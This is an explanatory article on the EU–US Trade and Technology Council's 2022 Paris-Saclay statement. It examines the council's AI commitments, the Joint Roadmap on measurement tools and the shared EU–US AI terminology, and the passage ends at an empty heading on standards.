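# The EU–US Trade and Technology Council's Paris-Saclay Statement of May 2022 and Its Commitments on AI

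## What is the Trade and Technology Council, and why was AI on its agenda?

The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) is a forum in which ministers and officials of the European Union and the United States coordinate their policies on trade and technology. The two sides set it up in June 2021. On 16 May 2022, after their second ministerial meeting, at Paris-Saclay, they issued a 48-page joint statement that covered Russia's invasion of Ukraine, supply chains, export controls and online platforms, among other subjects. Nine paragraphs of its first annex concern artificial intelligence (AI). The two sides used them to announce a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating and measuring "trustworthy AI", meaning AI with properties such as safety, reliability, fairness and transparency. They published the roadmap in December 2022. Ministers met six times between 2021 and 2024, after which the council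 became inactive.

### A European proposal

The EU first proposed the council in 2020, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that interviewed officials, analysts and business representatives on both sides. Plans for a full EU–US free-trade agreement had collapsed, and the Trump administration had imposed tariffs on European steel. The Europeans wanted to keep a line of communication open, but the Trump administration ignored the proposal.

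A second attempt followed within weeks of Joe Biden's election. *A new EU-US agenda for global change* (2020) lists what the European Commission, the EU's executive, hoped to do with the incoming administration, from vaccines to ocean protection. In its press release, the Commission asked for a Trade and Technology Council, which the law review eucrim said was meant to ease trade and develop compatible standards.

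As part of the plan, the European Commission wanted a "Transatlantic AI Agreement" that would serve as a model for regional and global standards in line with the values the EU and the US shared. The argument was that, because the two account for about a third of world trade, a standard they both adopt has a good chance of spreading to everyone who sells to them.

Biden agreed to the council, and the two sides launched it at their summit on 15 June 2021. *Launch of EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a short report in the Brussels news bulletin Agence Europe, described its two tasks as avoiding trade barriers and developing common standards for new technologies. The European Parliament Think Tank's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2021) described the years before as a time of low cooperation and several sources of tension, and credited the change of administration in Washington with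 reviving the relationship.

But the two sides wanted different things from the council. According to CEPA, the Americans pitched it as a tool against China, while the EU did not want an exercise in "China bashing". Some American veterans of earlier trade talks thought it unambitious. Its modest scope appealed to the EU because it avoided disputes over American food and did not threaten EU plans to regulate digital technology. This partly explains why the later work on AI dealt with tools and vocabulary rather than the content of each side's rules.

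Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai chaired the council for the United States, and European Commission executive vice-presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis chaired it for the EU. Ten working groups did the detailed work on technology standards, climate and clean technology, supply chains, the security of communications networks, data and online platforms, the misuse of technology, export controls, investment screening, small firms' use of digital tools, and global trade challenges. American agencies and Commission departments led the groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), and Congress had no formal role in approving what the groups produced.

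### What the two sides said about AI in Pittsburgh

Ministers first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. Their closing text, the *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (Office of the US Trade Representative, 2021), included a full annex on AI. They declared that they would develop trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values. They also agreed that AI policy should be proportionate to the risks of each use. Under this risk-based approach, a system's makers and users owe more care the more likely and severe the harm it could do.

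The two sides used their strongest language about social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct and treating them better or worse according to the score. They opposed "rights-violating systems of social scoring". They had "significant concerns" that authoritarian governments were piloting such systems to control whole societies, by silencing speech, punishing peaceful assembly and reinforcing unlawful surveillance. They named no government and did not say which scoring systems they considered "rights-violating".

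The two sides were less enthusiastic about each other's plans, which they only "note", a diplomatic term for acknowledging something without approving it. The United States notes the Commission's proposal for a law on AI, and the European Union notes the American work on a risk management framework.

In the practical part of the annex, the two sides said they intended to uphold the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cooperate on projects such as privacy-protecting AI, and study together AI's effects on jobs and wages. They also intended "to discuss measurement and evaluation tools", for instance for accuracy and for reducing bias. The 2022 roadmap grew out of that last intention, which at this stage did not commit anyone to produce anything.

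Responsibility for AI was at first spread across working groups. Working Group 1, on technology standards, was responsible for AI standards, while Working Group 6, on the misuse of technology, covered social scoring and projects on trustworthy AI. By May 2022 Working Group 1 had a dedicated AI subgroup, which the two sides justified by saying that AI was relevant to several of the groups.

### The meeting at Paris-Saclay

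France hosted the second meeting because it then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, the body in which the member states' governments sit. The USTR's *Week Ahead Guidance for the Week of May 15, 2022* (2022) lists a reception planned for Sunday evening at a château with the French foreign minister Jean-Yves Le Drian, the economy minister Bruno Le Maire and the trade minister Franck Riester, followed by a working dinner. On Monday the co-chairs were to meet at the École normale supérieure in Saclay from 8:30, first to discuss strategy and then the working groups' topics, before meeting outside stakeholders at 11:45 and the press at 1:30. With only the rest of the morning for ten working groups' topics, ministers can hardly have gone through the AI text line by line. Officials had already agreed a draft of the whole statement on the Thursday before the meeting.

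Vestager, Dombrovskis and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, represented the EU, and Raimondo and Tai represented the United States. Blinken attended only on Sunday, 15 May. The Office of the Historian's *Antony John Blinken*, the State Department's record of the secretary's travels, lists him at the meeting in Paris that day and in Abu Dhabi on 16 May. He joined Vice President Kamala Harris there to offer condolences for the death of the president of the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *Harris, Blinken Pay US Condolences in Abu Dhabi, Seek to Boost Ties* (2022).

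The published versions of the statement differ in how they list the co-chairs. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) names all five, Americans first. The European version, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), also names all five, but Europeans first. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) names all but Blinken, although the department's fact sheet on the meeting, *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Establishes Economic and Technology Policies & Initiatives* (2022), lists him as a co-chair.

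Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, less than three months earlier, and the war dominated the meeting. Agence Europe's *EU and Washington compromise on joint statement ahead of their Trade and Technology Council* found the 12 May draft broadly in line with the council's original aims. The one major difference was that paragraphs on Russia now came first. CEPA counted 56 mentions of Russia in the final text. The text was gentler on China, which many Americans had wanted the council to focus on. Some member states' representatives had asked for the passages on unfair trade practices and coercion to name China, but the draft that Agence Europe saw named no country there. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2022), held before the meeting, an American official promised reporters that the council could "walk and chew gum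 at the same time", dealing with Russia while continuing to work on China.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the council's working group on export controls, the rules that stop firms from selling sensitive goods to certain buyers, had already brought American and European officials together. In the White House text, the co-chairs called that groundwork "indispensable" for their joint measures against Russia, though this claim should be treated somewhat cautiously because they were assessing their own forum. CEPA agrees that the council brought the right people together, but points out that both sides make their main decisions on export controls elsewhere.

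AI was a small part of all this. It comes first in the statement's list of results since Pittsburgh, but probably only because the list roughly follows the numbering of the working groups.

### A draft law and a draft framework

In May 2022 neither side had finished its policy on AI, and the two drafts were of very different kinds.

In the EU, the Commission had proposed the AI Act, a law that would bind companies across the Union once the European Parliament and the member states had agreed on a text. It would ban some uses of AI and set requirements for others that it defined as high-risk, including requirements on risk management. Science|Business' *EU and US edge closer together on AI* (2022) gave real-time facial recognition as an example of a use that the Act would largely prohibit.

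A law like this sets requirements in general terms. It may require a system to be accurate, but developers still have to find out how accurate, who will check it and how. In the EU, much of that detail goes into harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular law. Companies need not follow these standards, but most have good reason to, because the law presumes that those that do meet the requirements the standards cover. The standards bodies had begun work on risk management and trustworthiness for the AI Act well before the Act was adopted.

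The United States had nothing comparable at federal level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, had published the first draft of an AI Risk Management Framework after taking comments from industry, academia and civil society. The framework is voluntary guidance that organisations can use to identify the risks of their AI systems and decide what to do about them. According to Science|Business, this left judgements about risk to the companies that make the systems. The White House was also working on a bill of rights for AI. The magazine called the EU and US domestic strategies "poles apart", which seems fair.

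Both sides had, however, endorsed the 2019 Recommendation on AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The recommendation is a non-binding set of broad principles, such as transparency, safety and accountability. It gave the two sides a shared vocabulary, including the word "trustworthy", but it lets a government follow the transparency principle either by passing a law or by publishing a leaflet.

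### Why both wanted a common way to measure

A technical standard is a document in which experts set out an agreed way to build, describe or test something. Standards allow a bolt from one factory to fit a nut from another. For AI, a standard might specify how to calculate an error rate, which test data to use, and what a developer must record about the result.

Standards help trade when buyers and regulators in different places accept the same ones, and hinder it when they don't. Suppose a firm in Ohio sells software that sorts job applications. Its American customers want to know the error rate over all applicants, while a European standard calls for separate error rates for men and women, with different test data and different paperwork. Neither demand is unreasonable or aimed at foreigners, but the firm now has to test and document its product twice. A large company will pay for that,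 but a small one may decide that Europe is not worth the trouble. Trade officials call this a non-tariff barrier because it keeps goods out without a customs duty.

The two sides had this problem in mind from the start. In the USTR text from Pittsburgh, they recognised that regulation with a legitimate purpose can accidentally create trade barriers, and that these are hard to remove. This made it attractive to act while the AI Act was still a proposal and the AI RMF a first draft, when officials could try to align definitions and test methods before companies had spent money complying with two sets.

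Businesses also wanted transatlantic cooperation on AI. Two weeks before the Saclay meeting, the European digital industry's association, DIGITALEUROPE, published *Transatlantic cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2022) with Jerry McNerney, a Democratic congressman who chaired the Congressional AI Caucus. They urged the negotiators to align AI standards and set common principles for assessing risk as early as possible, because differences in regulation could delay innovation. The association represents companies that would save money from this alignment, but its argument about cost is still valid.

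Besides helping trade, ways of measuring AI systems would serve each side's own needs. If the duties on an AI system depend on its risk, someone has to assess that risk, and in 2022 the methods for doing so were immature. Sebastien Krier, an AI policy expert at Stanford University, told Science|Business that measurement tools for trustworthy AI meant ways of checking things like error rates or testing how fair a system is. A European inspector enforcing a law and an American company following voluntary guidance could both use a good test of this kind.

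Measurement was also politically easy, because it did not require the United States to accept a binding law or the EU to weaken one. Both the Pittsburgh and Saclay statements reserve each side's regulatory autonomy. A common test method is compatible with that autonomy, since each side can still decide what score a system needs and what happens if it falls short.

A common test might spare the firm in Ohio a second round of testing, but for the same reason the firm would still have to meet whatever legal requirements the EU attached to the result. Some disputes about AI are also about whether a use should be allowed at all, rather than how to measure it. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington think tank, told Science|Business that the council should draw red lines around uses such as facial surveillance "that should simply be prohibited". Making face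 scanners more accurate would not have answered his objection and might well have strengthened it.

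## What does the statement say about AI, and how firmly?

The statement covers AI in its main text, which the ministers issued in their own name, and in its first annex, which holds the conclusions of Working Group 1. In the main text, paragraph 10 concerns research, 19(i) the results since Pittsburgh, 20 the tasks ahead and 23 regulatory autonomy. Paragraphs 7 to 15 of the annex give the detail. The ministers endorsed all the annexes, but in the main text they sound more confident about the roadmap and the privacy project than the officials doing the work do in the annex.

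### Done, under way or intended

The table sorts the statement's AI undertakings by verb, because the verb shows how firm each one is. If ministers have "established" something, it already exists. If they "are working to" do something, they have started but do not promise to finish, and if they "intend to" do it, they may not have started. The table uses the wording of the White House text. The main-text passages on AI are the same in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council version, apart from spelling and the order of the two names.

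| Status in May 2022 | Undertaking | Main statement | Annex I | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done | AI subgroup | "formation of" | "was established" | – |
| Under way | Talks between the Commission, standards experts and NIST on measurement and risk | – | "have initiated cooperation" | None |
| Under way | Workforce study | "have launched" | "are preparing" | None |
| Under way | Survey of social scoring | – | "has commissioned" | None |
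| Under way | Shared hub/repository of metrics and methods | – | "are working to develop" | None |
| Under way | Interoperable approaches to managing risk | – | "are working towards" | None |
| Intended | Expert exchange on the OECD Recommendation | – | "intend to undertake" | None |
| Intended | Interoperable terminology | – | "intend to work on" | None |
| Intended | Joint roadmap | "is working to develop" | "intend to develop" | Draft at the next ministerial |
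| Intended | Privacy technology project | "is working to develop" | "intend to identify" | Launch by the next ministerial |

By May 2022 the two sides had completed one item on this list, the creation of a committee.

The roadmap, which became the best-known result of the AI work, was still only an intention. In paragraph 19(i) the ministers wrote that the subgroup was already working on it, but in paragraph 20 they "look forward to working together on" it, and in the annex officials only "intend" to develop it. The only firm commitment is that "a draft will be shared" at the next meeting. They did not say with whom, and officials can share a draft without agreeing on it. They went further and issued a first roadmap in December.

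It is also odd that officials were already working on the hub when the roadmap meant to support it was still an intention. By the next ministerial, in December 2022, the hub too had become something the two sides "aim to build", according to the White House text.

The two sides mostly used the word "committed", which might seem stronger than any of these verbs, for things that nobody could check. In paragraph 10 they are committed to exchanging information about their research agendas, and in the annex they are committed to coordinating "as appropriate" with the bodies that write standards.

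### What the undertakings would have involved

The expert exchange was the most modest of the AI commitments and would not require either side to change anything. EU and US experts would tell each other how their own side was carrying out four initiatives: the AI Act, the AI passages of a European declaration on digital rights, the American AI bill of rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The exchange was meant to advance the OECD Recommendation on AI. None of the four initiatives was final at the time.

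The shared hub/repository was a more ambitious plan to collect metrics, such as the difference in error rates between men and women, and methods for measuring them. The officials hoped it would provide a basis for "further exchanges and discussions" on how to test AI systems and reduce bias. They did not promise that a regulator would accept a result because the developer had used a method from the hub. The firm in Ohio would have found the list useful, but it might still have had to test its software twice.

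The officials also wanted "interoperable" approaches to managing risk, meaning approaches that differ but work together without duplicated effort. For example, a company that had already documented its risks under the AI RMF might be able to reuse most of that work to comply with the AI Act. This is a much less ambitious goal than common rules, and a sensible one given how different the two drafts were.

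The work on terminology had the same aim. The officials named robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and accuracy as technical characteristics, and safety as a "socio-technical" one, which depends on people and circumstances as well as software. A program that spots tumours in scans may be accurate but still unsafe in a hospital where nobody checks for its mistakes. A shared safety test is of little use if Americans and Europeans mean different things by "safe", so it made sense to work on definitions early.

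### Why nobody is legally bound

A treaty is an agreement by which states or international organisations mean to bind themselves under international law. Its drafters normally show this with words like "shall" and "agree", and with clauses on entry into force. The AI paragraphs have neither; they are part of a joint statement of intentions that the ministers "issued" after a meeting. If the hub was never set up, neither side could take the other to court and no company could rely on the statement before a judge, so a side that did nothing risked only some embarrassment at the next meeting.

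The statement has no legal force, which fitted the modest scope that, according to CEPA (2024), had appealed to the EU. Governments can agree on such a text quickly and without a parliamentary vote, but their successors can easily abandon it.

The two sides could have made firmer commitments on AI even without a treaty. On the day of the meeting, they signed an administrative arrangement for sharing information about international standards. It was modest, but its named contact points made someone on each side responsible for responding. They signed no similar arrangement for AI. An arrangement on AI research followed on 27 January 2023, covering weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health, electricity grids and farming. According to the White House text of the May 2023 ministerial statement from Luleå, Sweden, that arrangement too expresses an "intent to support collaboration".

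As a further safeguard, the ministers declare in paragraph 23 that the partnership takes place "in full respect of the regulatory autonomy" of both sides and of their "institutional orders and frameworks". Neither side could therefore cite the statement to demand a weaker AI Act or an American equivalent. The reference to institutions matters because the commissioners at Saclay could not promise what the European Parliament and the member states would adopt, and the American secretaries could not speak for Congress.

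### What is missing

The AI paragraphs contain no budget and do not name anyone as responsible for the work. Most of the undertakings have no deadline, so it would have been hard to show that anyone was late. No deadline runs past the next ministerial meeting, which the ministers planned to hold before the end of 2022.

The two sides also did not mention general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, or any risks particular to the most capable of them. This is understandable, since OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, but the text was soon out of date. Accuracy is harder to define for a model that writes code, gives medical advice and drafts letters than for a program that only sorts job applications, because the model has no single error rate. At Luleå, a year after Paris-Saclay, the ministers decided to give generative AI "special emphasis" in the work on the roadmap.

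### The workforce study

The officials also planned three side projects: an economic study of AI and work, a project on privacy technology, and work on social scoring. Only the study has a clear published result.

The EU and US planned the study as a survey of earlier research with two case studies, an American one on recruitment and a European one on logistics and warehousing. The European Commission and the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, produced the final version, the White House's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Future of Workforces* (2022). It came out on 5 December 2022, the day of the next ministerial meeting. According to a note on the cover, its views are not necessarily those of the United States, the EU or its member states, so the study did not set out a joint position.

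The economists argued that AI could affect different workers than earlier machines did. Computers and robots took over routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as rules. These tasks were common in middle-paid jobs such as office clerk and machine operator. AI learns from examples, so it can also do things that nobody knows how to write down as rules, including much of what highly educated people do.

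Part of the evidence came from the economist Michael Webb, who compared job descriptions with the text of patents. If a doctor's job description includes "diagnose patient's condition" and AI patents also describe diagnosing conditions, the method counts the job as more exposed to AI. Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers and optometrists were among the most exposed. The measure is clever, but a patent only shows that somebody has thought of automating a similar task, and employers may never adopt the technology.

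The effects economists could observe were small. Only 3.2 per cent of American firms used AI between 2016 and 2018, but these firms employed 12.6 per cent of workers because large firms adopt it more often. In the EU, 8 per cent of firms with more than ten employees used it in 2021. Among the American firms that used AI, 15 per cent reported that it had increased their employment and 6 per cent that it had reduced it.

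For the recruitment case, the American economists interviewed four firms, an industry group and one academic in the summer of 2022. They found AI at nearly every stage of hiring, from writing the advertisement to screening applicants, and almost all the interviewees were worried about bias. In one example from earlier research, advertisements for science and technology careers were meant to be gender-neutral, but an algorithm that minimised cost showed them to more men because young women were more expensive to reach. The interviewees, several of whom sell AI hiring tools, also believed that AI could make hiring fairer if firms applied it correctly.

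In the warehousing case, the economists described how a handheld scanner shows a worker in an Amazon warehouse which item to fetch next, where it is and how long she has, often about a minute. New workers need only hours of training, which makes them easy to replace. The economists also compared productivity with wages in five EU countries and found that productivity had grown faster in all but Italy. They suggested that management by algorithm, together with workers' weaker bargaining power, could partly explain this. The evidence is thin, because the figures go back to the 1990s, long before most warehouses used AI, and because wages in the sector roughly kept pace with productivity in the United States, where Amazon is based.

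The economists recommended more training for displaced workers, public support for AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, and regulators with enough expertise to inspect algorithms. The Brussels think tank Bruegel, in *A high-level view of the impact of AI on the workforce*, called these ideas sensible "as far as they go". It saw the study as a sign that EU and US views might be converging, but pointed out that the study mentions the AI Act only in passing and omits the EU's proposed rules on managing platform workers by algorithm. The two sides were most likely to disagree on those subjects.

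The study also dated quickly. It includes, as a curiosity, a paragraph by GPT-3, an early language model, on the benefits of AI for workers. *Adoption of generative AI will have different effects across jobs*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, later found that generative AI threatens a different part of the logistics industry. Administrative jobs, including those of logistics managers, are particularly exposed, whereas the European case study had concentrated on workers who fetch and carry goods.

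### Privacy-enhancing technologies

Privacy-enhancing technologies let people analyse data without seeing the personal details in it. For instance, several hospitals can train a model together while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. These technologies appealed to both the EU and the US because medical AI needs a lot of data and European law restricts how organisations share it.

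In the annex, officials intended to hold a joint workshop, choose a project and launch it by the next ministerial. By December they had chosen a subject, and the two sides announced that they "will work on" a pilot to assess these technologies and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) in health and medicine. *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Advances Concrete Action on Transatlantic Cooperation* (2022), the White House fact sheet on the December meeting, lists the pilot as something the two sides were working on. The AI section of the Luleå statement does not mention it, and neither side appears to have published any results.

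The United States did more on privacy-enhancing technologies with Britain than with the EU. The two governments ran prize challenges on these technologies, and NIST's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* is part of a series in which the agency and a British government unit discussed what they had learned. This suggests that the subject itself did not prevent the US and the EU from doing more.

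### Social scoring

On social scoring, the ministers wrote in paragraph 19(i) that the two sides were working together "to identify and oppose" systems that violate rights. The officials were more cautious and also considered making such systems less harmful, which is much weaker than opposing them. They recalled the opposition that both sides had stated in Pittsburgh and reported that the Commission had ordered a survey of social scoring around the world to help them develop "a common understanding" of such systems, their risks and "possible mitigation steps".

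The Commission does not appear to have published the survey, and the AI sections of the December 2022 and May 2023 statements do not mention social scoring. One difficulty may have been deciding what counts as social scoring. A thorough survey would probably have had to consider credit scores, or the systems that welfare offices use to select claimants for checks, and both exist in Europe and America.

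The EU's ban on social scoring did not depend on the survey. The Commission had proposed it in its draft AI Act of 2021, before the council's first meeting, and European data protection authorities welcomed the idea that June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission regards social scoring by governments or companies as a "clear threat" to fundamental rights. The final Act prohibits it, and companies and public bodies in the EU have had to comply since February 2025.

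## What did the Joint Roadmap plan, and which of its tools were made?

Ministers released the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) at their third meeting, outside Washington, on 5 December 2022. Seven of its eleven pages contain the plan, and the other four describe each side's existing policies. The officials acknowledged that the two sides might disagree on who should assess an AI system's risks, whether the law should make companies manage them, and how much to leave to voluntary measures. They did not try to settle these questions, and planned work that would be useful even if the two sides disagreed. They appear to have published only one of the planned tools, a list of shared terms.

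### Three strands

The plan has three strands, each with its own group of experts. The first group would agree on shared terms. The second would cooperate on international standards and collect tools for trustworthy AI, including the shared hub/repository from the Paris-Saclay statement. The third would monitor and measure risks, using a tracker of known and emerging risks and tests that work in both the EU and the US. The plan uses the OECD's broad definition of "tool", which includes procedures and training methods as well as software.

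They divided the work into short-term and long-term objectives:

| Subject | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Map how EU, US and international documents use terms such as "risk" | Develop or revise a shared understanding of them |
| Standards | Survey international standards and each side's part in writing them; choose some for cooperation | Cooperate on the chosen ones in the standards bodies |
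| Tools | Set a process and criteria for selecting tools | Find metrics and methods for the hub; maintain it |
| Risks | Decide how to track risks and how to research tests | Create benchmarks; forecast future risks |

The Joint Roadmap gives no dates for either list and does not mention money. Nearly everything on the short-term list is preparation. The experts would first set criteria for the hub and later add to it and maintain it, but no objective covers setting it up. This may just be loose drafting.

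### Why accuracy is not enough

The Joint Roadmap's most useful passage, on testing, points out that accuracy (the share of answers a system gets right) is not enough to judge whether the system is fit to deploy. That depends on where people use it and on the harms and benefits that could follow.

Suppose the firm in Ohio tests its CV-screening program on 1,000 old applications, 600 from men and 400 from women, after experienced recruiters have marked which applicants were qualified. The program's results match the recruiters' judgments for 910 applications, so it is 91 per cent accurate. But it is wrong about 30 of the men and 60 of the women, which are error rates of 5 and 15 per cent. Nearly all the mistakes are rejections of qualified people. The effect of these mistakes depends on how the firm uses the program, even though its accuracy stays the same. If a recruiter uses it only to decide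 which applications to read first, the mistakes delay some applicants by a few days, but if the program sends out the rejections itself, qualified women lose interviews without anyone noticing.

Under the AI RMF, which was then in its second draft, the firm would consider how likely such mistakes are and how serious their consequences would be, then decide how much risk to accept. It might retrain the program, have a person read every rejection, or decide that the gap is tolerable. NIST cannot stop the firm from selling the program, although American laws against discrimination still apply.

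The AI Act, as the Commission had proposed it, classed recruitment software as high-risk because it affects access to employment. Before selling the program in the EU, the firm would have to show that it manages risks, uses good data, keeps proper documentation, provides for human oversight and achieves high accuracy. The firm could do this check itself for some kinds of high-risk system but would need an outside body for others. It would consult the harmonised standards to find out whether a gap of ten percentage points is too large.

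The firm could use the same test results in both places if both sides accept the test method. Margrethe Vestager described a similar goal in late November 2022, saying that companies should eventually be able to comply with both regimes using a "single set of tools", according to Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (2022).

### The draft in Brussels

The Commission asked the member states to endorse the roadmap even though it was not binding. It sent them the text with the Council of the EU's *Draft EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022) and warned that talks with the Americans could still change it. The Council of the EU's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), from 29 November, shows two of the remaining differences in brackets. A passage on using international standards included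 a reservation for the needs of each side's legal system, which the Americans wanted to limit to standardisation. The Europeans wanted to specify that the hub would not constrain either side's "regulatory" activities. The final roadmap includes the European addition but not the American one.

The member states' ambassadors had the revised statement before them on the evening of Friday 2 December, three days before the ministers met, according to the Council of the EU's *Coreper I, 2 December 2022* (2022). The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agenda, Permanent Representatives Committee (Part 1)* (2022) lists a possible decision to approve a third revision in writing.

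### Too vague, or a practical start?

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, told Science|Business that the roadmap was welcome but that its objectives on standards "lack concreteness". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which wanted the two sides to implement the OECD's AI principles, objected that a roadmap does not by itself protect democratic values or human rights. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU wanted common testing standards to lead to mutual recognition, so that each side would accept the other's checks. Mutual recognition would have helped the firm in Ohio far more than a shared list of methods, but the officials did not include it.

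Others were more positive. Bernd Lange, who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, saw the roadmap as confirmation that the two sides meant to set global standards together. In *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the roadmap a "solid effort" to turn the council's general ideas into action. Business Roundtable (2024), an American business lobby, later recalled applauding its release.

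The two camps disagreed less than this suggests, since Omaar also thought the council still had to prove it could carry out the plan, and regarded cooperation on standards as the main test. Uuk's criticism seems right about the text, because an official can "promote participation" in a standards body for years without anyone being able to tell whether it worked.

### How two definitions became one

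The group working on terms finished first. In May 2023, in time for the next ministerial meeting at Luleå, it issued the first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which defines 65 terms. The experts chose terms that were essential to a risk-based approach and whose definition would help the two sides cooperate. For most terms, they set an EU and a US definition side by side, then adopted one, combined the two or wrote their own. Not all of these EU and US definitions come from official sources. The "EU definition" of a chatbot, for example, comes from the Oxford English Dictionary.

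For "safety", the EU column describes preventing accidents in machine learning. An accident here means unintended, harmful behaviour caused when developers give the system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make some other technical mistake. The US column has a definition from an international standards document: under defined conditions, an AI system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The experts adopted the US wording in full.

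The choice matters because the EU text is about what goes wrong in development, while the US text is about effects on people and things outside it. If the CV-screening program wrongly rejects a qualified woman, that could count as an accident under the EU text. Under the agreed definition it is hardly a safety problem, because nobody's life, health or property is in danger, and the firm would have to treat it as bias instead. But the agreed wording is easier to test and also covers AI systems that do not learn from data.

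For "robustness", the experts combined the American and European definitions. The American definition is short and covers only technical robustness, which means that a system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances. The European one also covers "social" robustness, which means that the system takes account of the setting in which it operates. The final version uses the American phrase to explain technical robustness and the European text for the rest. This definition is broader than the American one, but a tester would struggle to quantify social robustness.

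The experts' final definition of "trustworthy AI" lists the EU's three components (lawful, ethical and robust), followed by NIST's characteristics, such as safety, privacy and the management of harmful bias. A company can find both sides' expectations in one place, but it still has to work through two lists.

### The second edition, and the missing word

The experts left another 41 terms "pending" because legislation or other official processes might still settle their meaning. These included "artificial intelligence", "harm" and "risk", even though the list is about risk-based approaches. One term, "validation", is both defined and listed as pending, which suggests some haste.

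The Commission and NIST invited comments on the list for four weeks in the autumn of 2023 and received 34 contributions. Six experts handled the revision, three from NIST, one from the Commission and two from outside organisations. The second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2024, added 13 terms and amended 24. Some of the additions, including "prompt" and "confabulation", reflect the spread of generative AI. Confabulations are the false but plausible statements that such systems produce.

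Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of "an emerging consensus". With only 34 contributions, this is weak evidence, since people who didn't comment on the definition of "scalability" may have agreed with it or may not have cared about it.

Four of the new entries correspond to terms on the old pending list: AI systems, their life cycle, training data and deepfakes. The second edition does not define "risk". The experts had removed comments on pending terms at the start of their review, so they would not have considered a suggestion for defining it.

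Yet a definition of risk would probably not have been hard to write. In the roadmap's appendix, both sides already describe risk as a combination of how likely something is and how serious its consequences would be. The main difference is that NIST also counts good consequences, while the proposed AI Act was concerned with harm. By April 2024 the European Parliament had adopted the text of the AI Act, which defines risk. The experts took their definition of a deepfake from that text, but did not take its definition of risk or explain why.

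The Joint Roadmap gave nine examples of terms that needed compatible definitions. After two editions, the experts had defined five of them: trustworthy, bias, robustness, safety and security. They had not defined risk, harm, risk threshold or interpretability.

### Did the experts get ahead of the legislators?

After the roadmap came out, consumer organisations objected that the council was the wrong place to define such terms. European laws on product safety and chemicals already define words like "safety" and "risk", and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of them. The AI Act was still under negotiation, and American lawmakers were discussing their own bills. The organisations argued that if officials and experts agreed on a narrow meaning of "bias" first, they might pre-empt elected legislators and leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers.

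The pending list largely answers this objection. The experts excluded terms under legislative discussion to avoid interfering, and the 41 terms on the list include many that the AI Act depends on, such as "provider", "user" and "substantial modification". They also said they did not aim to harmonise the two legal systems completely.

However, they did not apply this rule consistently. They defined "input data" in the wording of the AI Act proposal while that proposal could still change. They also defined "accuracy", "robustness" and "bias", which mattered for the Act's requirements even where the law did not define them. The worry about "bias" also had some basis. The first edition describes harmful bias as systematic "errors" that produce unfair outcomes. But if a firm had always favoured men, a program that faithfully copied its past decisions might make no error in the technical sense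 and still be unfair. The second edition describes harmful bias in terms of negative effects instead of errors, so the consultation seems to have improved the definition.

There is little sign that the list constrained legislators. By 2024 the experts were instead basing their definitions of deepfakes and training data on the AI Act. The list has no legal force, and a European judge would start from the Act. The list could still influence the people who write technical standards, who often look for existing definitions, but this would be hard to trace.

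### The hub, the tracker and the joint tests

The hub does not appear to exist. The officials had planned to make it public online, possibly with ways of measuring AI's effects on the environment. The Commission and NIST presented the roadmap at an event before the Luleå meeting, and *TTC Working Group 1*, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Dialogue's one-page summary of the event, lists the hub as something for "the longer term". In the AI section of the Luleå statement, the ministers promised only further progress on tools in general. They did not mention the hub there or in the AI section of their last statement, from Leuven in April 2024.

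One reason may be that the officials wanted to build the hub on agreed terms, which were not settled until 2023. They also had to decide which tools to include. The consumer organisations noted that the OECD's existing collection contained many metrics from individual companies, including large AI developers, and wanted the new hub to favour peer-reviewed methods. The hub would also have needed a clear advantage over the OECD's collection.

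The Joint Roadmap also planned a risk tracker, but neither side seems to have published one. The tracker was meant to use reports of real incidents to sort risks by context and use, and to keep adding new ones, including risks that arise when several systems interact. At Luleå, the ministers still said only that they "intend to" develop a catalogue of existing and emerging risks, now including those of generative AI, according to the White House text. They did not mention it in the AI section of their Leuven statement.

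There is also no sign of the joint tests. The nearest thing in the White House text from Leuven is a planned dialogue between the European AI Office, a Commission body that helps to enforce the AI Act, and the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. They would exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. This could have helped prepare for common tests, but sharing information about benchmarks involves much less than running the same test and accepting the result.

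### Standards

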